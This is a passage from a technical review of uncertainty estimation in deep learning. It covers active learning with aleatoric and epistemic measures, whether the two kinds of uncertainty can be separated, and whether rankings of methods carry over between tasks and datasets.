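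It is surprising that aleatoric uncertainty helps, since extra labels can't remove it. Hofman and colleagues suggest that it is high near the boundary between classes, where labels help the model locate the boundary. Suppose the probability of class A rises gradually from 0 to 1 along some feature. The predicted class changes where the probability crosses 0.5, which is where aleatoric uncertainty is highest. A model judged by accuracy needs to find that point, and labels from regions where the probability is 0.01 or 0.99 help little. If the benchmarks used log loss, accurate probabilities away from the boundary would matter more, and the ranking of the measures might change.

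Estimation error is another possible reason. The experiments of Wimmer and colleagues showed that when the training set is small, as it usually is in active learning, a model's aleatoric estimate partly measures a lack of data. Adding it to the epistemic estimate may then recover some of the epistemic uncertainty that the epistemic estimate misses.

Total uncertainty had a substantial advantage on one of the tabular datasets and a less clear one on CIFAR-10, possibly because the datasets differ in label noise. Hofman and colleagues point out that CIFAR-10 images have little aleatoric uncertainty, so the total and epistemic measures should differ less. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from one dataset or one type of data, because the ranking of methods can change considerably.

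Batch size could matter too. All these benchmarks acquire at least 100 labels at a time, while the optimality results for expected error reduction and BALD apply only to choosing one. A score that is ideal for choosing one example can fill a large batch with near-duplicates. None of the three studies varied the batch size separately from the dataset, so we can't tell from them how much of the epistemic measures' weakness comes from large batches.

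### Why BALD can work despite poor estimates

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, by contrast, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that selecting examples to label with BALD worked better than selecting them with the entropy of the average prediction, which is the total uncertainty measure from the log loss. They used experimental setups from two of their earlier papers, so their comparison differs from the one in *probly* in more than the choice of measure.

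The result is puzzling because, in these experiments, BALD was a worse estimate than entropy of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. Using entropy as the estimate means assuming that data would eventually remove all of the model's uncertainty. If a good labelling score had to predict the long-run reduction in uncertainty, entropy should have performed better than BALD.

Their explanation is that BALD is better at estimating a short-run quantity, which is how much the next label will reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. For the coin of unknown bias, BALD scores the next toss at 0.28 bits, and the toss reduces the entropy of the belief about the bias by exactly that amount whether it lands heads or tails. The short-run estimate is therefore right, but the same number can be far off as a long-run estimate.

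Bickford Smith and colleagues checked this in simulations with exact Bayesian updating. One model predicted coin tosses and the other predicted draws from a normal distribution, after 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 observations. BALD's error was smaller as an estimate of the information gained about the parameters in the next step than as an estimate of the long-run reduction in predictive uncertainty. They don't claim that this holds in general. The result fits active learning, where the team will retrain after the next batch and doesn't need a forecast about unlimited data.

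Learning about the parameters is still only a proxy for better predictions. A label for the hairless cat may provide a lot of information about parameters that affect few other inputs. In earlier work, Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore proposed *expected predictive information gain*, which measures how much information a label would provide about the outputs for inputs the user cares about. They report that it can choose better examples to label than BALD.

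### Labelling by the true regret

If epistemic measures do badly, the cause may be poor estimates rather than the idea of labelling where the model has most to learn. Hofman and colleagues raise this possibility, and Paplhám and colleagues tested it by replacing the estimate with the true regret, computed from repeated labels. They used seven datasets from DCIC, a collection of images with several human labels each, in areas such as microscopy, plankton and tree species. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet usually started with 500 labelled images and received 500 more in each of eight rounds.

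In one version, labeling an example revealed the share of annotators who chose each class. Choosing examples by true regret then performed within 3% of random choice on every dataset. In the other version, labeling an example revealed only the most common label, and choosing by true regret did worse than random choice in every run on six of the seven datasets. Across the five datasets where the regret rankings of methods were stable, the median change in average accuracy was −0.2% in the first version and −4.0% in the second.

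Standard scores from the same network, such as entropy or margin, beat the true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons. Even a perfect estimate of regret would therefore not have fixed the labelling rule on these datasets. The table shows the four datasets on which the researchers also tested standard scores in the single-label version. "Best standard" is the best of nine scores, chosen after the experiment, so it somewhat overstates how well standard scores perform.

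| Dataset | Random, average | True regret, average | Best standard, average | Random, final | True regret, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiceBone | 0.771 | 0.775 | 0.791 | 0.780 | 0.804 |
| Pig | 0.510 | 0.477 | 0.513 | 0.519 | 0.523 |
| Plankton | 0.872 | 0.856 | 0.887 | 0.875 | 0.899 |
| Turkey | 0.817 | 0.809 | 0.843 | 0.829 | 0.855 |

The last two columns show that, after the final round, the true regret was ahead of random choice on all four of these datasets and on five of the seven overall. Its low averages therefore come from the earlier rounds. A team with a labeling budget of this size that cares only about the final model might prefer the true regret to random choice, although the averages suggest the opposite.

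Single labels may have produced worse results because they can make the model more overconfident about ambiguous images. Suppose annotators split 60/40 between "cat" and "dog" on an image, and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.95. Its regret under the log loss is 0.56 nats, which may be high enough for the image to be selected. If the label that comes back is "cat" and retraining raises the probability to 0.99, the regret increases to 1.18 nats. Training on the full 60/40 split would have moved the prediction toward 0.6.

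The true regret did better on a dataset of faces whose apparent age several people had estimated. Paplhám and colleagues started with 100 labelled faces and added 100 per round for ten rounds, retraining only the last layers of a network. When labelling a face revealed all its age estimates, the true regret led to a lower error than random choice for all fourteen methods. With a deep ensemble, for example, the average error was 6.32 years with random choice, 6.12 with the true regret and 6.09 with the ensemble's own epistemic estimate. The method's own epistemic or total estimate beat the true regret for ten of the fourteen methods. When labelling revealed only the median age, the true regret beat the method's own epistemic estimate for ten of the fourteen.

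## Whether aleatoric and epistemic estimates can be told apart

In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) explain why someone might want separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates. Their example is a camera system that fails to identify an object. If the object is in full view but unfamiliar, the system should ask a person, who may recognise it. If something hides the object, a person can't do better, and the system needs a new picture. The system can choose the right remedy only if the two causes raise different estimates.

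The aleatoric and epistemic estimates can therefore be separated only if each one follows the true level of its own kind of uncertainty and does not respond to the other kind. De Jong and colleagues call the first requirement consistency and the second orthogonality.

Tests of consistency alone can't show that a method separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose four images have true aleatoric and epistemic values of either 0 or 0.5, with one image for each combination. Their totals are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. A method that reported this total as both its aleatoric and its epistemic estimate would have a correlation of 0.71 with each true quantity, even though its two estimates were identical.

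### Estimates that rise and fall together

Mucsányi and colleagues carried out the first large test of whether aleatoric and epistemic estimates can be separated. They compared eighteen methods on ImageNet, starting from a pretrained network, and nineteen on CIFAR-10, where they trained every network from scratch.

For the twelve methods that produce a second-order distribution, the researchers computed the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the entropy decomposition and measured their rank correlation across the test images. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. A decomposition from another mathematical family gave similar results.

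Even at the lowest of these values, the two scores would rarely support separate decisions. If two scores with a rank correlation of 0.78 follow a joint normal distribution, only about 2% of the images in the top tenth for epistemic uncertainty are in the lower half for aleatoric uncertainty, compared with half if the scores were unrelated. The hairless cat from the introduction, which is unfamiliar but unambiguous, would have to be among those 2%.

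One likely cause of the correlation is that both estimates come from the same set of predictions. When all the networks are almost certain of the same class, their average entropy and their disagreement are both close to zero. The estimates can be high only on images where some networks are unsure or contradict each other, so including easy images is enough to produce a positive correlation.

Mucsányi and colleagues also tried to make the estimates less correlated by corrupting the images, which should add epistemic uncertainty. On ImageNet the correlations fell only slightly. On CIFAR-10 the shallow ensemble's estimates, previously the least correlated, became more correlated. The epistemic estimates were also notably good at predicting human disagreement about ImageNet labels, which is supposed to be the role of the aleatoric estimates.

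### How much correlation is unavoidable

Aleatoric and epistemic estimates would be somewhat correlated even if both were perfect. ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous photographs than clear ones, so a model has fewer ambiguous examples to learn from, and these photographs tend to have more of both kinds of uncertainty.

To estimate how much the data contribute to the correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced the model's aleatoric estimate with the entropy of repeated human labels and kept its epistemic estimate. The rank correlation between label entropy and the epistemic estimate was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. They concluded that the data could not account for correlations above 0.78, so the decomposition formulas must cause them.

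However, the correlation between the true quantities could be higher than 0.45. The comparison uses label entropy as a reference for aleatoric uncertainty but relies on the model's own estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and errors in either can hide a strong relationship. For example, the true quantities might have a correlation of 0.87, while label entropy has a correlation of 0.6 with true aleatoric uncertainty and the model's estimate has a correlation of 0.7 with true epistemic uncertainty. If the errors are independent, the measured correlation is 0.87 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.37.

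Mucsányi and colleagues also found a less correlated pair. With the Mahalanobis distance as the epistemic estimate and the output of an ordinary classifier as the aleatoric one, the rank correlation was 0.15. Both estimates were also informative, which low correlation alone does not guarantee, since random numbers would be uncorrelated too. The Mahalanobis method was the best detector of corrupted images and had almost no relation to human disagreement, while the ordinary classifier predicted that disagreement about as well as most other methods.

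The pair is less successful if epistemic uncertainty means regret. The Mahalanobis method had an advantage because it was tuned on corruptions similar to those in the test, and it was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones on ordinary images. The pair separates ambiguity from one kind of corruption, which is a narrower result than separating ambiguity from a lack of knowledge.

### What human disagreement can measure

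Aleatoric estimates can be tested more directly than epistemic ones, because repeated labels show how much people disagree about an image. Mucsányi and colleagues used ImageNet-ReaL, a set of new labels from several annotators for ImageNet photographs, and compared each method's scores with the entropy of the annotators' votes. Almost all methods reached a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46. The exception was the Mahalanobis method, at about zero.

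Even a perfect score could not reach a rank correlation of 1 in this test, because all photographs with unanimous labels tie at an entropy of zero. If 70% of the photographs were tied, a score that ranked the rest correctly and above the tied ones would reach √(1 − 0.7³), or about 0.81. Ties therefore explain part of the shortfall but probably not all of it.

Measured disagreement is noisy when each image has few votes. If one annotator in ten would choose a different label for a photograph, there is a 59% chance that five annotators all agree and the photograph counts as perfectly clear. With fifty annotators, as in CIFAR-10H, that chance is about 0.5%. Mucsányi and colleagues consider the exact amount of disagreement noisy, so they also tested whether scores could identify images with any disagreement. The ranking of methods on ImageNet changed, which suggests that the methods also differ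 in how well they rank ambiguous images against one another.

Collecting more votes would not show why annotators disagree. De Jong and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which ten people labelled the emotion on each face. People may disagree because the expression is ambiguous, or because the decisive features are present but hard to spot. A better observer could resolve the second kind of disagreement, so it is not purely aleatoric. In ImageNet, annotators may also disagree because a photograph shows two objects and both labels are correct.

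Repeated labels estimate how a particular group of people would answer a particular question. This is the right target for a system that has to predict such answers, for example to decide which images need several annotators. But the labels are only an approximate reference for irreducible uncertainty.

### Changing one source at a time

De Jong and colleagues avoided human labels by manipulating the training data. They trained models on 1% to 100% of a dataset, which should change epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. In a second experiment, they randomly changed the labels of 0% to 100% of the training examples, which should mainly change aleatoric uncertainty. They used two image datasets, a small table of wine measurements and a set of brain recordings.

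Since nobody can observe the true uncertainties, the model's error rate stands in for whichever one the experiment changes. The researchers averaged each estimate over the test set and calculated its correlation with the error rate across the training runs. Four correlations make up the *Uncertainty Disentanglement Error* (UDE):

UDE = ¼ × (|*r*(aleatoric, noise) − 1| + |*r*(epistemic, size) − 1| + |*r*(aleatoric, size)| + |*r*(epistemic, noise)|)

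Here *r*(aleatoric, size) is the correlation between the aleatoric estimate and the error rate as the dataset size changes, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The first two terms measure consistency and the last two orthogonality. Perfect separation gives 0. A method that reports total uncertainty under both names gives 0.5 if the total follows the error rate perfectly, since the four terms are then 0, 0, 1 and 1. Two estimates that are uncorrelated with the error rate also give 0.5, because the terms are 1, 1, 0 and 0.

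The researchers compared the entropy decomposition with an alternative they call Gaussian logits, in which the network outputs a mean and a variance for each class before the softmax. The average variance is the aleatoric estimate, and the variation of the means across sampled networks is the epistemic estimate. The table gives the UDE averaged over the four datasets. Flipout, one of the methods, learns a Gaussian distribution for each weight in the last layers.

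| Method | Gaussian logits | Entropy decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| MC Dropout | 0.729 | 0.460 |
| DropConnect | 0.564 | 0.459 |
| Flipout | 0.507 | 0.363 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.590 | 0.434 |

The entropy decomposition did better in 15 of the 16 combinations of method and dataset. De Jong and colleagues recommend using it with deep ensembles, although Flipout has a lower average error. The decomposition rarely had problems with consistency. Most of its error came from a lack of orthogonality, because the aleatoric estimate changed with the amount of data and the epistemic estimate changed with label noise.

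On ImageNet, an ensemble of three networks trained from scratch had a UDE of 0.248, with consistency terms of 0.001 and 0.026. The epistemic estimate hardly responded to label noise, with a correlation of 0.015, but the aleatoric estimate had an absolute correlation of 0.947 with the error rate when the amount of data changed. Only the epistemic estimate therefore passed both tests. This result depends on using mutual information as the epistemic measure, since the correlation with label noise was 0.687 for the measure that averages the divergence over all pairs of networks. The result also comes from a single run with four dataset sizes and four noise levels.

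Researchers disagree even about the direction of the error in aleatoric estimates. De Jong and colleagues found that the estimate rose with dataset size for three of the four methods on CIFAR-10. When Mucsányi and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 10%, 50% and 100% of CIFAR-10, a deep ensemble's aleatoric estimate fell from 0.235 to 0.103 and then 0.084. Training time may explain the difference. De Jong and colleagues trained for more passes on smaller datasets because, on toy data, a fixed number of passes left the model underfitted and its aleatoric estimate too high. A network that instead memorises a small dataset can be overconfident, which makes the estimate too low.

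Pretraining may also matter. An ensemble that de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned from a single pretrained network had a UDE of 0.545 on CIFAR-10, worse than using total uncertainty for both estimates. Its members disagreed very little, and both orthogonality terms were above 0.9. An ensemble trained from scratch had a UDE of 0.332, but it also had more members and a simpler architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate pretraining. Pretraining also can't explain all the correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found, because their CIFAR-10 networks weren't pretrained.

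The UDE has its own weaknesses. It uses correlations, which ignore the size of a change, so an aleatoric estimate that rose steadily from 0.30 to 0.31 as the data shrank would count as a complete failure of orthogonality. It also averages over a test set, and De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that good averages don't guarantee separation on individual images, which the camera system needs.

Epistemic uncertainty also should not necessarily stay constant when labels become noisier. Suppose we estimate the probability of a class from the labels of 1,000 similar examples. The variance of the estimate is about 0.00001 if the true probability is 0.99 and 0.00024 if it is 0.6, so the noisier labels increase expected regret under squared loss 24-fold. Under log loss, expected regret is about 1/2,000 nats in both cases. The orthogonality test is therefore a fair test of mutual information in this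 simple setting, but it can penalise correct behaviour in measures based on variance.

### When the true quantities are correlated

De Jong and colleagues prove that if the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties are correlated, good estimates of them must be too. Paplhám and colleagues provide evidence that the true uncertainties often are correlated. They used repeated labels to calculate the aleatoric uncertainty of each test image and the model's regret on it. The table shows the rank correlation between these two reference values for networks trained on one label per image. For the log loss, it also shows the correlation for networks trained on the share of annotators who chose each class.

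| Dataset | One label, log loss | One label, zero-one loss | Vote shares, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.87 | 0.22 | not tested |
| Plankton | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Treeversity#6 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Pig | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.16 |

Overconfidence can produce such a correlation. A network trained on single labels may be almost certain of "cat" both for a photograph that all annotators label "cat" and for one on which they split 60/40. The log-loss regret is then close to zero for the clear photograph and large for the ambiguous one, as in the active-learning example with the same split. Under the zero-one loss, both regrets are zero because "cat" is the better answer for both photographs. This helps explain why the correlation is so much weaker in that column.

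A correlation around 0.9 between a method's two estimates on CIFAR-10 may therefore partly reflect the data. This conflicts with the estimate by Mucsányi and colleagues that a correlation of at most 0.39 was unavoidable there. The two groups used different epistemic quantities: regret includes errors that all the networks share, whereas the quantity Mucsányi and colleagues used includes only the networks' disagreement. They also computed a bias term, the distance between the human label distribution and the model's central prediction, which is much closer to regret. That term's correlation with label entropy was above 0.59 for every method on CIFAR-10 and between 0.45 and 0.52 on ImageNet.

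The correlation of 0.87 may be too high, because both reference values come from the same votes. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9999 and all fifty annotators agree. Then the label entropy and the regret are both practically zero. If one annotator clicks the wrong button, the entropy rises to 0.098 nats and the regret to 0.086. Careless votes therefore raise both values and increase the correlation.

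Mucsányi and colleagues showed that the entropy decomposition's aleatoric and epistemic estimates rank inputs in nearly the same order on these datasets, so a user gains little from having both, whatever the cause. Paplhám and colleagues showed that one can't tell from this correlation whether the formulas or the data are responsible. On ImageNet, where the closest available reference value is about 0.5, the formulas still look like a large part of the problem.

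### The Pareto gap

Paplhám and colleagues measure how useful the two estimates are together, rather than comparing them with each other. Their measure is based on their theorem that the best rule for limiting both risk and regret ranks inputs by a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic values. A method that estimated both well could reproduce every such ranking by adjusting the weights. They compute the *Pareto gap*, which measures how far a method falls short of this, in four steps.

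1. Rank the test images by the weighted sum of the true values, for 51 different weights. For every possible number of accepted images, record the share rejected, the average risk and the average regret. These points are the best achievable trade-offs.
2. Do the same with weighted sums of the method's two estimates, using several hundred combinations of weights.
3. For each best trade-off, find the method's nearest point, counting only the quantities on which the method is worse. Average these distances.
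4. Divide by the average distance for a random ranking, so that 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than chance.

The calculation divides risk and regret by their values when the model answers everything. For example, suppose a best trade-off rejects 20% of the images and reduces risk to 0.50 and regret to 0.30. If the method's nearest point also rejects 20% but has a risk of 0.53 and a regret of 0.34, the distance is √(0.03² + 0.04²), or 0.05. A random ranking leaves risk and regret at 1, so its distance is √(0.5² + 0.7²), or 0.86.

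The value of having two estimates is how much smaller this gap is than the gap of the best single score, whether aleatoric, epistemic or total. Most of the datasets can't show this value, because the true risk and the true regret rank the images similarly, so one good score is almost enough. The exceptions were Pig and Treeversity#6, with networks trained on vote shares. Combining a method's two estimates reduced the gap by a median of only 4% on Pig and 9% on Treeversity#6, leaving gaps of 0.40 and 0.28.

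These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the weights on the test images. On Treeversity#6, however, the methods varied in ways the median doesn't show. The combination reduced the gap by 22% for BatchEnsemble, a variant of a deep ensemble that uses fewer computing resources, and by 1% for PostNet, an evidential method. Separate estimates can evidently help, but two datasets provide little evidence about when they do.

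The results on CIFAR-10H show that the correlation between two estimates indicates little about their quality. NatPN, in the table below, is another method that directly outputs a second-order distribution.

| Method | Correlation of its two estimates | Gap, best single score | Gap, best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.999 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.772 | 0.269 | 0.262 |
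| DDU | 0.643 | 0.318 | 0.264 |
| NatPN | −0.625 | 0.348 | 0.280 |

As expected, less correlated estimates gained more from being combined. But the evidential network had by far the smallest gap, even though its two estimates are practically the same score. On this dataset, a small gap is evidence of a good ranking, not that the two estimates can be told apart.

### Why evidential estimates are hard to interpret

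The evidential network's epistemic estimate may be the wrong size despite its good result, because the gap divides risk and regret by each method's own values. The network's average regret on accepted images was the highest of the fourteen methods, at 0.81 nats compared with 0.14 for the deep ensemble. Its epistemic estimate was the best at ranking images by regret under the log loss, but came thirteenth under the Brier loss.

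Bengs and colleagues also object that a network can't learn a second-order distribution faithfully from ordinary labels. An evidential network's output works like a tally of imaginary examples, and a larger tally means less epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.7. The network could output 7 cats and 3 dogs, or 70 cats and 30 dogs. If training minimises the log loss averaged over the second-order distribution, the expected loss is 0.664 nats for the first tally and 0.616 for the second, and it approaches its minimum of 0.611 as the tally grows without limit. Training therefore pushes the network towards complete certainty about the probabilities, whether it has seen ten similar images or ten thousand.

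Applying the loss to the average prediction instead doesn't help. Both reports average 0.7, so they have the same loss, and we can't tell from the data which is better.

Designers add a penalty that pulls the tally down, and the penalty's strength affects the reported uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues used a maximum strength of 1 on CIFAR-10 but had to reduce it to 0.001 on ImageNet, where the larger value prevented the network from learning. Paplhám and colleagues left the penalty out on several datasets because, on the face-age data, any positive strength made the network predict all ages as equally likely. An evidential score can still rank inputs well, but its value can't be used to measure how much knowledge the network lacks.

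### Errors that all the networks share

Ensembles avoid this problem because their spread comes from actual differences between trained networks. But they can miss an error that all the networks share. Jiménez and colleagues examined this by retraining models on many datasets drawn from a known synthetic process. According to Paplhám and colleagues' summary, second-order methods captured only part of the variation between the retrained models and none of their bias, the error that remains after averaging over the models.

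A score that omits the bias can still rank images well. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found that most methods' scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.8 with their bias term, although the relationship weakened on corrupted images. Networks often make uncertain predictions on the images where they share an error, so a score can identify those images without measuring the error itself.

Bias does, however, seriously distort the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9, and three networks predict 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52. Mutual information, the epistemic estimate, is about 0.0005 nats, while the actual regret is 0.37. The aleatoric estimate is 0.69, while the true value is 0.33. The total of 0.69 is still correct, because the loss wrongly attributed to ambiguity is exactly the loss caused by the networks' lack of knowledge. A system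 that withholds doubtful answers would therefore handle this image properly, but the camera system would keep taking new pictures of an object that a person could have named.

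## Whether rankings of methods carry over to other tasks and datasets

A team choosing an uncertainty method can rarely test every option, so it relies on published benchmarks, which usually cover a different task or dataset. These benchmarks are useful only if the methods rank in roughly the same order on the team's own task and data.

Researchers compare two tasks by ranking the same methods on each and computing Spearman's rank correlation between the rankings. Paplhám and colleagues did this for fourteen methods with networks trained on CIFAR-10. They ranked the methods by how well their epistemic estimates ordered the test images by regret, then by how well the same estimates detected images from a near out-of-distribution set. The correlation was 0.18. Of the 91 pairs of methods, 50 were in the same order in both rankings, and chance alone would give 45 or 46.

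Two tasks' rankings can also have a low correlation because one of them is mostly noise. To check this, researchers retrain the networks from a different random seed and compare the rankings on the same task. Regret rankings from two seeds had an average correlation of 0.93, and OOD rankings had one of 0.91. If both tasks had the same underlying order, this much noise would lower the correlation between them only to roughly √(0.93 × 0.91), or 0.92, so noise can't explain the correlation of 0.18.

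The small number of methods is a more serious limit. With only fourteen, a correlation below 0.53 is not significantly different from zero at the 5% level. If we treat the fourteen as a sample of all possible methods, a correlation of 0.18 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4 to 0.65, so small differences between such correlations mean little.

### The same methods on different tasks

The table shows how closely the regret ranking matches the rankings from other tasks. APPA-REAL is the dataset of faces, each with several age estimates. The DCIC figures are medians over five datasets and leave out three others, whose regret rankings varied too much between seeds to use.

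| Regret ranking compared with | CIFAR-10H | DCIC, median | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, another seed | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| OOD detection, near | 0.18 | not tested | 0.64 |
| OOD detection, far | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Only selective prediction gives a ranking of methods similar to the ranking by regret. The rankings for OOD detection and active learning also differ from each other, with correlations of about 0.35 on CIFAR-10 and a median of −0.21 on DCIC. The feature-based method DDU was best at detecting far OOD datasets on CIFAR-10 but came thirteenth of fourteen in active learning. A deep ensemble was first in active learning and first or second in OOD detection, but eighth by regret.

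Active learning retrained each method on 2,000 to 10,000 images, whereas the other tasks used networks trained on 45,000, so differences in rank may reflect training-set size as well as task. The variational Bayesian network came fourth by regret and last in active learning, but its accuracy was low whichever measure was used to select images for labelling. Its drop in rank is probably due more to how it learns from small datasets than to its uncertainty estimates.

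The correlation also depends on which methods are included, because a method that does badly at everything makes the tasks look more alike. NatPN was last in both kinds of OOD detection, in selective prediction and by regret. Without it, the correlation between regret and OOD detection falls from 0.18 to −0.03 for the near set and from 0.04 to −0.20 for the far sets. The correlation between regret and selective prediction falls only from 0.96 to 0.95. The disagreement on CIFAR-10H is therefore not due to a few weak methods. But a benchmark with many weak methods could show high agreement even if the order of the good ones changed completely between tasks.

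The higher OOD agreement on APPA-REAL depends on the training labels. The correlations in the table, 0.64 for the near set and 0.47 for the far sets, come from networks trained on all the age estimates for each face. With networks trained on one age per face, they fell to 0.17 and 0.02, even though the regret ranking was still stable across seeds, at 0.89. The APPA-REAL results therefore don't establish that OOD detection is a good test of regret for age estimation in general.

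Changing the loss can alter a ranking almost as much as changing the task. On CIFAR-10H, regret rankings under two losses had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44. Under the Brier loss, the correlation between regret and selective prediction was 0.64, and it rose to 0.87 with the area proposed by Traub and colleagues. A claim that two tasks agree therefore needs to specify the loss and, in some cases, the type of area.

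### When selective prediction and regret disagree

On CIFAR-10H, the methods rank similarly for selective prediction and regret because expected loss and regret order the images almost identically. For a typical method, regret makes up 69% of the expected loss on this dataset.

Paplhám and colleagues weakened this link on DCIC by training networks on the annotators' vote shares instead of single labels. The networks' predictions moved closer to the annotators' votes, so less of the remaining loss was regret. The clearest case is Treeversity#6, a set of tree photographs:

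| Treeversity#6 | One label per image | Vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Share of expected loss that is regret | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Correlation of expected loss and regret across images | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Correlation of the two method rankings | 0.98 | 0.25 |

With vote shares, regret rankings from two seeds still correlated at 0.82, so noise is not the main reason for the low correlation of 0.25. A selective-prediction benchmark would have been little help in finding the method with the best regret estimates.

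However, method rankings can be similar even when expected loss and regret are only weakly correlated. On Pig, another DCIC dataset, the correlation between expected loss and regret across images was 0.50 with vote shares, slightly lower than on Treeversity#6, yet the two method rankings had a correlation of 0.81. A method can be good or bad at both tasks even when the tasks require different orderings of the images. The explanation by Paplhám and colleagues shows when the rankings can differ, but it can't be used to predict by how much, because there is essentially only one clear example.

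### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Mucsányi and colleagues also compared tasks on ImageNet, using more kinds of scores but no measure of regret. They treated each pairing of a method with one of three confidence formulas as a separate entry and correlated the entries' results across metrics. Most correlations were moderate. OOD detection was nearly unrelated to the other metrics, while the area under the accuracy curve largely followed accuracy. Each method appears three times, so the entries are not all independent.

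The relations between tasks also differed between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, the metrics for predicting human disagreement correlated with accuracy, whereas on CIFAR-10 they formed a separate group.

The researchers then kept each metric fixed and compared the rankings on the two datasets. The correlation was at most 0.5 for nine of the thirteen metrics, and the best method also changed for nine of them. The table shows six of the thirteen metrics.

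| Metric | Correlation of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rankings |
|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.61 |
| Area under the accuracy curve | 0.53 |
| AUROC for detecting errors | 0.52 |
| AUROC for detecting corrupted images | 0.37 |
| Classification accuracy | 0.22 |
| Rank correlation with human disagreement | 0.08 |

All thirteen correlations are positive, so CIFAR-10 results somewhat predict ImageNet results. But if the rankings follow a joint normal distribution, then at a correlation of 0.5 the better of two methods on CIFAR-10 is also better on ImageNet only about two thirds of the time.

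Near-ties between methods do not fully explain why the rankings change. In detecting errors, most methods were within 0.014 of the baseline on ImageNet and within 0.02 on CIFAR-10, where all methods except Mahalanobis also had an area under the accuracy curve above 0.99. Yet the rankings for these two metrics carried over better than those for detecting corrupted images, where the methods differed widely.

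The human votes for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 were collected in different ways, and the resulting differences in reference labels probably contributed to the lowest value in the table. SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weights saved during training, did worse than the baseline at predicting human disagreement on ImageNet but was among the best methods on CIFAR-10.

The networks also differed, with a WideResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Even the rankings by accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 between the two setups. The experiment shows that conclusions from a typical CIFAR-10 setup may not hold in a typical ImageNet setup, but it doesn't show whether the images, the architecture or the pretraining cause the difference.

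Two other studies, the *probly* benchmark by Hofman and colleagues and the CIFAR-10 tests by Paplhám and colleagues, also agree only in part. The deep ensemble was strong in both. The two evidential methods were among the worst detectors of far sets on ImageNet in the *probly* benchmark, but came sixth and seventh of fourteen in the CIFAR-10 tests.

### Robustness to corrupted images

Mucsányi and colleagues also got different results on the two datasets in their corruption tests. To put accuracy and AUROC on a common scale, they subtracted the value for random guessing from each score and divided the result by the largest possible improvement over random guessing. For example, an AUROC of 0.80 becomes (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.60.

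Accuracy fell by a similar amount on both datasets, but the scores kept identifying errors well only on ImageNet. This pattern held for every method except Mahalanobis.

Calibration showed the same contrast. At the mildest severity, calibration error on ImageNet generally held steady, and it improved for one evidential method and the shallow ensemble. On CIFAR-10, calibration became much worse for the shallow ensemble and the unmodified network. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's more varied training images may be the reason, but the networks also differed between the two datasets.

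The CIFAR-10 result matters most for a system with a fixed threshold. If its uncertainty scores separate right from wrong answers less well as image quality drops, the system lets through more errors at the same time as the model makes more of them.

### Cases where rankings do carry over

Other studies found more stable rankings when they kept the task fixed. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tested how well 27 methods detect the errors of models that locate items on a computer screen. For models with openly available weights, the study compared rankings between every pair of settings, where a setting is one model on one dataset. The rankings were positively correlated in all 120 pairs, with an average correlation of 0.705. They carried over best between datasets when the model stayed the same, and less well for models available only through a company's interface.

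*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) reports similar stability for regression. It computes a reference value for epistemic uncertainty from an assumed statistical model and ranks methods by how well they match it. Agreement between the rankings on different datasets, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.78, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement. W is not directly comparable to a rank correlation, because the average correlation between pairs of *m* rankings is (*mW* − 1)/(*m* − 1). A W of 0.78 therefore corresponds to an average correlation of 0.56 for two rankings and 0.73 for five.

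The choice of reference slightly affected the ranking. Methods based on Gaussian processes had an average rank of 4.0 when the reference assumed a Gaussian process and 4.6 otherwise. This study also compared very different families of methods, including decision trees and neural networks, and large differences between families make a ranking more stable. Mucsányi and colleagues compared variants of a single network, which is a harder test of whether rankings carry over.

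Rankings can also change between datasets within the same task. *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (2026) covers 22 datasets of drug properties, and the decision-tree method LightGBM performed best on many of them but poorly on others. On the DCIC datasets, the label format made a large difference. When each image had one label, the evidential network had the best regret ranking under the log loss on seven of eight datasets. When the labels were vote shares, it was not the best on any dataset, and no method was best on more than three.

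### Whether a change in rank matters

A rank correlation does not measure the size of the gaps between methods. Two methods can swap ranks between datasets because their true relative performance changes, or because they perform so similarly that their order is due to chance. Even a real difference may be too small to affect anyone's choice of method.

In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) separate the first two possibilities. They trained six methods on small regression datasets, drawing 50 different training sets of each size. They scored the predictions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far a predicted distribution is from the observed value, with lower values being better.

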